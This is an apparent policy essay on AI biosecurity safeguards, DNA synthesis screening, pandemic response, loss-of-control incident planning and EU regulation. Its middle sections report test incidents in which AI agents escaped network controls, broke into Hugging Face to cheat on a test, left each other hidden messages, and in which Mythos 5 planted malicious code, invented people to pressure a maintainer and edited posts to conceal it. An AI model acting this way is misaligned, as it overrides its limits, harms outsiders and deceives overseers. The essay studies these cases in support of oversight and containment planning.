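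Almost all of these studies also concern novices, who may not be the most dangerous users. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Chan and colleagues expect experts in relevant fields to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. They add that organised groups can turn better information into real capability more easily than a lone attacker, because they can pool skills and equipment.

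### How well the safeguards hold

In autumn 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the nonprofit SecureBio tested the model's trained refusals and separate filters using requests for help evading DNA screening. An early version with the filters switched off rarely refused, although earlier models tested this way had refused more often. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

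This is a good example of defence in depth. One layer had nearly disappeared between versions, but the filters still worked, and outside testers found the fault in time for OpenAI to fix it before the release on November 17. The case also shows that a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Refusals in a test don't show how well a safeguard will hold up against a patient user, either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards.

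Filters of this kind do not protect open-weight models, so their developers have to rely more on leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, much as Moonshot left out hacking material. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers then trained the model further on such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to do some of the work the filtering was meant to prevent. Filtering raises the skill and effort needed for misuse, but it can't make an open model permanently safe.

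Specialised biological models are a particular problem because many are freely available. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Restricting the main chatbots would not affect these tools, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for later defences.

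The safeguards on the main chatbots are also largely voluntary in the United States. Gounder points out that Anthropic chose to block the five scientists' chats and that no law required it to.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis is a natural place for a barrier because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Screening orders also works whether or not the customer used AI. Until recently, screening was voluntary in the United States, but on November 5, 2026 the White House issued a policy with penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check all orders above a minimum length with screening software that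 NIST has tested. New machines must refuse any job the software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress, while Kevin Esvelt of MIT says the minimum length leaves a gap an attacker could exploit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace these machines or buy them back, but does not require it. Gronvall also notes that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

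The largest gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. A supplier that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker is unlikely to be federally funded. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into one law that covers every supplier. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could also lead foreign suppliers to screen, because they want access to the American market.

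Even if most suppliers screened orders, some dangerous orders would get through. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a given sequence, an attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting an order through. With three independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could order directly from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers unsure which suppliers screen.

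Under the new policy, screening software will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, which makes repeated attempts riskier for the attacker. A hacker can often fail to break into a computer network many times without consequences, but someone who orders a dangerous sequence might be arrested after the first failed attempt. Screening can therefore be worth having even if it misses many dangerous orders.

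AI may make screening harder. Chan and colleagues explain that conventional systems check sequences for similarity to known hazards, while AI can design sequences that work the same way but look different. In one set of tests they cite, AI agents beat the median human expert at several tasks, including evading screening. Newer systems are designed to predict what a sequence would do, and NIST will have to keep the standard up to date without guaranteed funding.

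Another weakness is that the policy does not take full effect until October 2027. If open models are only about four months behind closed ones in biology too, models as capable as today's best will be free to download well before then. Safeguards on closed models are therefore worth keeping, if only to give governments time to extend the screening rules and put them into effect.

### Why a month matters

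Once an attacker has released a disease, the number of people it infects depends heavily on how soon others respond. If cases double every d days, each case becomes 2^(t/d) cases after t days. With a doubling time of 3.5 days, there are about 8.6 doublings in 30 days, so

2^(30/3.5) ≈ 380

An authority that acts 30 days earlier therefore faces about 380 times fewer cases, for example 263 instead of 100,000. Health workers might be able to find and isolate the contacts of 263 people, but not of 100,000.

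To gain those 30 days, someone has to notice the outbreak while it is small. Doctors can report unusual clusters of illness, and laboratories can look for new pathogens in samples from patients, travellers and sewage. The United States does not do this well enough. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues treat COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in the country's biological monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to some classes of threat. If that is right, early detection is a sensible place to invest, as Narayanan and Kapoor propose, but governments cannot yet rely on it in place of model safeguards.

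Acting earlier also means acting on weaker evidence, so there will be more false alarms. A government that closed schools after every unusual cluster would soon lose the public's trust. Governments could reserve such disruptive measures for strong evidence and respond to weak signals with milder ones, such as further testing, extra hospital supplies and advice to doctors.

Slowing the spread of a disease has an effect similar to acting sooner. If masks and cleaner air lengthened the doubling time from 3.5 to seven days, cases would grow about 20-fold in 30 days instead of 380-fold. Clean indoor air also helps before anyone detects an outbreak, because ventilation and filters in schools and offices remove airborne particles every day, including pathogens that no laboratory has identified. They would also reduce ordinary respiratory infections in years without an attack.

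Protective equipment is less useful without a warning that an outbreak has begun, because few people will wear a good mask all the time. But if nurses, electricians and water engineers have reliable equipment in stock, they can keep providing the services everyone else needs to survive during an outbreak, even before there is a vaccine.

### A vaccine in 100 days

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on January 11, 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine against it 326 days later, on December 2, which was extraordinarily fast by historical standards. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, wants to move faster against the next threat. Its 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and manufacture at scale within 100 days of identifying a threat, according to The AI Track's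 *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*. In 2026 CEPI was still working towards that goal while also responding to an Ebola outbreak.

Having a vaccine 226 days sooner could prevent a huge number of deaths, but 100 days is still a long time for a fast-spreading disease. In theory, a single case would become about 400 million in 100 days if cases doubled every 3.5 days, and about 20,000 if they doubled every seven, though real outbreaks slow down as people change their behaviour and become immune. A vaccine developed in 100 days could therefore prevent most of the harm from the slower outbreak but would arrive too late for much of the faster one. Protective equipment and clean air would slow the spread until the vaccine was ready, allowing it to prevent more of the harm. After the hundredth day, factories would still need time to make enough doses,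 and clinics would need time to give them.

Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, whatever the source of an outbreak. She also supports DNA screening, but calls it only one tool among many. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on where most of the money should go. One can accept this position and still keep safeguards on models, which cost far less than a pandemic and work before anyone is infected.

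### Privileged access for defenders

OpenAI is trying to give defenders an advantage by letting them use a model that it does not offer to everyone. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* then announced a programme that gives vetted developers sponsored use of it to build defensive tools, together with access for selected American and allied government bodies. The work includes outbreak modelling, early detection and the development of treatments and vaccines. (The OpenAI Foundation has a biological programme of its own.)

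The first partners are working on several of the defences in the table. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model for DNA screening based on what a sequence does, to catch designs unlike any known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help its scientists find better treatment and vaccine candidates. CEPI has access for its 100 Days Mission. Most of these partners described what they hoped to do with the model, so it is too early to judge whether it has made anyone safer.

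The approach resembles Project Glasswing, and access has widened in a similar way. OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide in September (*Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026) and offered sponsored access to academic laboratories in October. Wider access helps more defenders but makes vetting more important. The five cases Anthropic reported involved scientists, so a job at a real laboratory is not sufficient evidence of good intentions. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get around identity checks and monitoring. OpenAI would need to monitor how approved users use the model as well as check who they are.

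Defenders in biology are also slower than defenders in software, and much of the delay comes from work that a model cannot do. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public, but the vaccine did not receive its first authorisation until December 2020. Trials, manufacturing and review took nearly all of that time. A better model may suggest better candidates, but the 100-day target depends more on factories that can switch products quickly, trial sites prepared in advance and regulators who have already agreed what evidence they will accept.

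## Responding when an AI system acts outside human control

An AI system that resists its operators might interfere with repairs or persuade someone to leave it running. Recovery is therefore less reliable than after a biological attack, when responders still control their own laboratories and hospitals. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

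Nothing on that scale has happened, but in July 2026 two organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked outsiders. Their responses give planners some evidence about how quickly people notice such behaviour and how well they can stop it.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of what followed, and the commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

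According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. Between July 10 and 13, they broke into its systems, ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They did this to cheat on the test, without being told to. Some of the test's tasks were impossible to solve as set.

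Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its own network, and on July 20 investigators found credentials that linked the two cases. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

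By then the agents had been reaching the internet for well over a week, and there had been earlier warnings. In May an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving each other messages and going online when they were not supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and closed the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7, and the next day agents were online again by a different route. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

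Once it understood what had happened, OpenAI blocked the test, cut its research environment's network access and began rebuilding the compromised systems. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model. It later put the remaining copies in restricted storage, including one it had not found until July 29. Its plan covers containment, alignment, incident response and monitoring, including monitoring of the models' written reasoning. OpenAI admits the stricter controls slow its research. It also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This is reassuring for customers, but the agents in this incident were running in a laboratory without that software and those instructions.

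### Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. It gave agents a simulated network to break into, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions it counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

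In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in a secure environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases the agent's attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

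AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on July 28, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. That is a very good response time, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran.

AISI published its report on August 4 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October 1 AISI had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment.

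AISI's researchers recreated the situation with simulated targets to examine whether Mythos 5 could be excused because it thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often did reason this way, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, although the problem was most marked in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that none of it is real. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

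Neither incident was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because staff could end the runs and the agents could not prevent it. Recovery worked in both cases, but the systems were trying to finish a task rather than to survive.

### A plan for when control has gone

Most work on this risk aims to keep AI systems from escaping control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) covers what people should do after one escapes. The answer depends first on whether they can regain control. If regaining it is possible but extremely costly, they need a response plan. If it is impossible, no response plan can help, and the only useful work is preventing that situation beforehand.

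Gruetzemacher divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which a system deliberately works against human control, and accidental ones, in which no system is trying to escape. For example, many trading agents might accidentally interact too quickly for anyone to intervene, or a country might come to depend on AI so heavily that it could no longer agree to switch it off.

Accidents call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic, prepared in advance and easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves its safe range. Breaking the connection usually ends the problem, because in an accident nothing is working to restore the connection. If the circuit-breaker fails, it should leave the systems disconnected.

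An adversary can adapt, so Gruetzemacher prescribes escalation for adversarial cases. People with increasing authority approve increasingly severe measures, and each measure stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The severity of the incident determines the class of response:

| Class | Adversarial cases: authorised escalation | Accidental cases: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|
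| 0: no serious limits on infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one | Automatic off-switches, isolated environments, points where a person has to approve the next step |
| 1: serious limits on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, acting jointly with other countries | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing power |
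| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and factories, despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

These measures deprive an AI system of the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity it needs to operate. Gruetzemacher has doubts about automatic triggers in Class 2 because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people.

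Containment only stops the damage from growing. People have to neutralise the threat before they reconnect everything, because it will return if the system still exists somewhere. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines or persuade people to release it. The surest remedy is to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is already close to existential.

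The July incidents show that this difficulty arises even with agents that are not planning to survive, because ending a run did not remove what the agent had left behind. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found material that earlier agents had left in the compromised service and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left on the public internet.

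### Accident or adversary

The same incidents are hard to place in Gruetzemacher's scheme. The agents were not seeking freedom from human control, which suggests an accident. But they looked for ways around obstacles, and Mythos 5 tried to hide what it had done, which is how an adversary behaves. Responders would do better to ask whether the system adapts to their actions, because they can observe that long before anyone determines what it was trying to achieve.

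In early July, OpenAI wrongly treated the agents' escape as an accident. It closed the known routes out and restarted the tests within two days, and the agents adapted. Gruetzemacher's rule for adversaries would have kept the tests off until someone had verified that the agents could no longer get out. OpenAI could not have been certain of that, since it did not know about the next flaw, but a longer pause would have given it time to examine the messages the agents were leaving each other. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important those messages were.

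Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the scheme and acknowledges that this is a serious limitation. In both July incidents, recognising that the agents needed to be switched off was much harder than switching them off. Gruetzemacher also expects that, without major regulation, only AI developers will be able to stop an adversarial system while it is still a Class 0 problem, and urges them to write their own response plans. OpenAI's experience supports that advice, but it was the victim, Hugging Face, that detected and stopped the activity on its own servers, so potential targets also need monitoring and response plans.

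Others have been working on emergency plans since 2025. Gruetzemacher credits one team at the research organisation RAND with a plan for organisational readiness and coordination, and another with an outline of the institutions a government would need first. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, grades incidents by how severe and lasting they are. It also recommends preventive limits on where AI systems work and what they are allowed to do there.

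RAND's Michael Vermeer has examined the most drastic options for responding to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: specialised AI programs that would hunt it or compete with it for computing resources, a shutdown of the global internet, and a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse would disable electronics. Vermeer found that a complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption may be enough to slow a system down, but concedes that the system would probably keep spreading. A hunting program might also need nearly as much freedom as the system it was hunting, and people would then have to worry about both.

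### When to pull the plug

Gruetzemacher proposes that people use a class of containment when the incident threatens about as much damage as the containment itself would do. That works if they know how bad the incident is. In practice leaders would be deciding on uncertain evidence, and one can add the uncertainty with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that the threat is real, s the chance that a shutdown would stop it, L the number of deaths it would otherwise cause and C the number of deaths from the shutdown. On expected deaths alone, the shutdown is worthwhile if

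p × s × L > C

Suppose a rogue AI system would kill a billion people, shutting down the power grid would kill a million, and the shutdown has an even chance of working. Shutting down the grid then reduces expected deaths whenever the probability that the threat is real is above 0.2%, or one in 500. But if leaders always acted at exactly that probability, on average 499 of every 500 shutdowns would be false alarms, and the 500 shutdowns would kill as many people as the one real one would be expected to save.

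No government would knowingly act on such odds, and Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown. But he also doubts that anyone could reach it quickly, and a fast-moving adversary would not wait. A plan that requires near-certainty may never be used, while a shutdown triggered by weak evidence could do terrible harm when there is no rogue AI. Better detection would ease the problem by raising p in real cases and lowering it in false ones, and anything that made a shutdown less deadly would also help.

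### Two kinds of resilience

One of Gruetzemacher's two proposals for resilience is to make a shutdown less deadly. If a country has stores of food and medicine and backup power for its hospitals, its leaders can order a shutdown with less fear of the consequences. In the example, preparations that halved the deaths from a shutdown would also halve the level of evidence needed to justify one. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher no state has acted on their findings. The same stores would help after a hurricane or an ordinary cyberattack.

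The other proposal is to make sure in advance that containment stays possible. Planners would list the conditions people need to regain control, then protect each one. For example, robots might need regular cryptographic permission from equipment that people control, with the check built into the hardware so that no software could override it. Power stations might keep manual shut-off switches that could not be disabled over a network, and restarting a station might require two people to be physically present.

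These ideas draw on work at RAND about physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. A far more intelligent system could not open a circuit whose only switch is a lever in a locked room, so defenders would not have to outthink it. It would have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the person with the key, but persuasion is a serious gap in this defense. Mythos 5 tried to persuade a software maintainer in July and failed, but a more capable system might choose its target better and could try many people at once.

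In the expected-loss model, food stores raise r, the share of the loss that recovery removes. Manual switches and hardware checks are closer to prevention because they are meant to keep a loss of control from becoming permanent, although they do not stop an AI system from escaping control in the first place. Much of what Gruetzemacher calls resilience is therefore prevention of the worst outcome, and all of it has to be in place before the incident.

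### Is it politically easy?

Gruetzemacher argues that these measures are easier to adopt than a pause in AI development, which is contentious, or a solution to alignment, which may not be technically possible in time. This is plausible for small circuit-breakers. AISI made its main changes in about two months and OpenAI accepted slower research almost immediately, both without a new law. But both acted after an embarrassing incident, and the burden fell on their own work.

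The larger measures look much harder. Gruetzemacher says that preparing for escalation is politically difficult and needs authorisation at the level of national security. Requiring a special chip in every robot would burden a whole industry, and one large country could undermine the rule by refusing to adopt it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that many of the measures might have little effect unless countries adopted them widely, and does not know which organisation could run the programme. The idle research on emergency food also gives little sign that governments are eager to pay for this kind of preparation, even where almost nobody objects to it.

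Releasing model weights openly would make some of the measures even harder. Class 1 containment assumes that authorities can reach the computers running the AI system. They could do that with a model in a few large data centres, but not with an open-weight model that people have copied onto their own machines. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour open releases, admit that such releases might make a superintelligence harder to control.

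### Would it deter a hostile system?

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter an AI system from trying to take over, because strong defences make success less certain. In a simple model, a system might value a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued obedience at 10. It would try if its chance of success were above 10%, so better defences that cut the chance from 50% to 5% would deter it.

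But if an AI system's operators are about to replace it with another model, it may value continued obedience at only 0.1, so that even a 1% chance is worth taking. Gruetzemacher recognises that such a system may take significant risks. A system that is not about to be replaced can instead wait until it is more capable or people depend on it more, in which case deterrence would delay the danger without removing it.

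For deterrence to work, the system also has to believe the threat. AISI's findings about Mythos 5 are discouraging, since a model that wrongly decides its targets are simulated may decide the same about a government's emergency plans. The agents in July seem to have pursued their tasks with little regard for what might happen to them afterwards. Deterrence might work better on a system that plans more carefully, but such a system would also be the best at finding a gap in the defences. Planners should treat any deterrent effect as a bonus and judge these measures by how well they would work against a system that was not deterred.

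### No second attempt

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against relying on recovery. Engineers normally learn from failures, as they did when early rockets exploded and early aircraft crashed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can learn this way only while their systems are too weak to defeat them. Sooner or later, they say, developers will run a system that could defeat them, and their methods will have to work on it the first time because nobody would be left to correct a failure.

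Testing weaker AI systems provides limited evidence about how more powerful ones will behave. A weak system may behave well because it would gain nothing by rebelling, and that can change as it becomes more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't repair after launch if conditions in space differ from those in the laboratory. They add that developers train modern AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, so developers can't check a system's aims directly. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

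If such a system existed and had aims that conflicted with human survival, r would be zero by definition, and better emergency plans could not make up for worse prevention. The argument depends on both conditions, and critics dispute that training would produce such aims or that any system would become so much more capable than all its opponents, including those with other AI systems. Gruetzemacher responds that security engineering could remove the easiest routes to a takeover, keeping more systems containable. This could raise the level of ability a system would need to take over, but it would not show where that level is.

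Some evidence from July supports the claim that capable systems may behave differently in tests. If a model often believes it is in a simulation, developers cannot easily tell whether its behaviour in a test, good or bad, predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

### Learning from smaller failures

The usual reply is that failures will come gradually, starting with systems that people can still control. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations will not hand over important decisions to an AI system until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system with a tendency to seize power would therefore probably show it early, when the damage would be limited. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, takes a middle position in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people could not recover from a failure by a system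 able to take over, but thinks they can learn a great deal about alignment from earlier failures.

July's incidents are good evidence for this view. Models that could not resist shutdown attacked outsiders in pursuit of a goal. Both organisations stopped them, published what had happened and changed their practices. Researchers could then recreate the behaviour and study it safely. If milder failures of the same kind also come before more serious ones, developers will have many chances to improve.

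People learn from a small failure only if they recognise it. OpenAI had relevant warnings in May, June and early July but restarted its tests anyway. The company that the agents attacked was the first to report the breach publicly. Competition could discourage developers from investigating every odd result, because stopping to do so would put them behind competitors that don't. A repair may also be misleading, because training a model until it no longer attacks anyone in tests could either fix its aims or teach it to recognise tests.

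Gradual failure weakens the argument that developers get no second attempt at controlling a superintelligence, but does not refute it. It gives developers more practice before the critical attempt, and whether that practice is enough depends on how closely the earlier systems resemble the later one. The chance to practice is also the best reason to invest in containment now. Planning for incidents with today's models is unlikely to protect anyone from a superintelligence directly, but it can help developers learn from more near misses while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

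### Losing the ability to switch off

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues warn that people might lose control gradually, without any incident to respond to. Governments serve people partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need workers and customers. If AI systems take over more of this work, these institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible, because a firm that keeps slower and more expensive human staff will lose business to one that does not. The losses also reinforce each other, because people with less economic power have less political influence and so are less able to pass laws to protect their economic power.

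Humans could gradually lose influence without any AI system rebelling, so Gruetzemacher classes this "slow capture" as accidental. Circuit-breakers are poorly suited to it because they need a clear trigger. An exchange can halt trading when prices fall by a set amount in a day, but a decline in human influence over 20 years has no obvious point at which to intervene. Holling's fisheries are a closer comparison, because catches looked healthy until the fish populations crashed.

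Dependence on AI also makes other incidents harder to contain. Suppose hospitals, food distributors and power companies come to rely on AI so heavily that shutting it down would kill ten million people instead of one million. In the earlier example, the probability needed to justify a shutdown rises from 0.2% to 2%. Leaders would hesitate longer, giving a hostile system more time. The staff who knew how to do the work by hand would have retired, so the country could lose the capacity to recover even if AI had improved every service.

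People depend completely on electricity without having lost control to it, so not all dependence is dangerous. Unlike AI systems, though, electricity makes no decisions and cannot resist the people who operate the grid. Kulveit and colleagues are also forecasting how institutions will change over decades, and voters may notice the trend and resist it, which would be easier if governments measured it. A hospital, for example, could run for one day a year with its AI systems off and record which services failed, how long staff took to restore them and whether the result was worse than the year before. If results steadily worsened, the hospital could train more staff or limit what it handed over to AI while it still had people who knew how to work without it.

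## European rules on AI release and on keeping services running

Banks in the European Union must rehearse the loss of important computer systems at least once a year under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025. A hospital could rehearse a day without AI in a similar way. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to look for severe risks and reduce them. Having both laws makes the EU a good place to compare the institutions that prevention and resilience produce.

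### What model developers have to do

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, are strictest for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission's list of systemic risks includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

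Developers of these models have four main duties, according to a summary by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model physically and digitally secure. A voluntary code of practice turns these duties into procedures. Regulators assume that developers who follow the code comply with the Act, while other developers have to prove compliance in their own way.

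Under the code, a developer sends a report on its model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before putting the model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report covers the model's characteristics, the risks the developer assessed and the steps it took to reduce them. The security measures protect unreleased model parameters, keep intruders off the network and guard against disloyal employees.

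The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. For less urgent cases they have up to 15 days, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They describe the harm, its causes and the corrective action, send an update every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These reports come after the harm, but they are mainly used to help prevent it from happening again.

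*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, but it still has to obey the Act.

### The Commission starts to enforce the Act

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the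 law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the market. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could restrict, withdraw or recall AI models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents.

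The EU amended the Act just before these powers began. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for many "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that assess whether someone can get a loan, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national arrangements that were not ready. The law firm Cooley confirms that the amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the AI Office's enforcement date.

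CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

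OpenAI and Anthropic faced further questions because their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to Euronext. The AI Office found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

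The Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin say this exemption covers the companies' tests. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, so they apply some duties long before release. The exemption also only partly fits the Hugging Face breach, which involved a commercial model as well as the unreleased one.

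### What DORA requires of banks

DORA requires a bank to identify the critical or important functions it has to keep running, such as making payments, and to work out which computer systems and suppliers each one depends on. The bank must set a target for how quickly each function has to return, keep backups on separate systems, and write plans for carrying on during a failure. It must test those plans at least once a year, including the plans for functions that rely on an outside supplier. The bank's board is ultimately responsible for all of this, even if a supplier caused the failure.

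A bank must send its supervisor a first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the fuller one. An incident counts as major if it affects critical services and is severe enough on measures such as the number of customers affected, the length of the outage and the cost.

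Supervisors also select some of the larger firms for simulated attacks, normally at least every three years. Testers study how criminals or hostile states would attack the firm, then try to break into its live systems. Only a few of the firm's staff know about the test, so it also shows whether the others notice an intruder and respond well. Such a test prepares a firm for an intelligent adversary much better than a plan for a flood or a power cut would.

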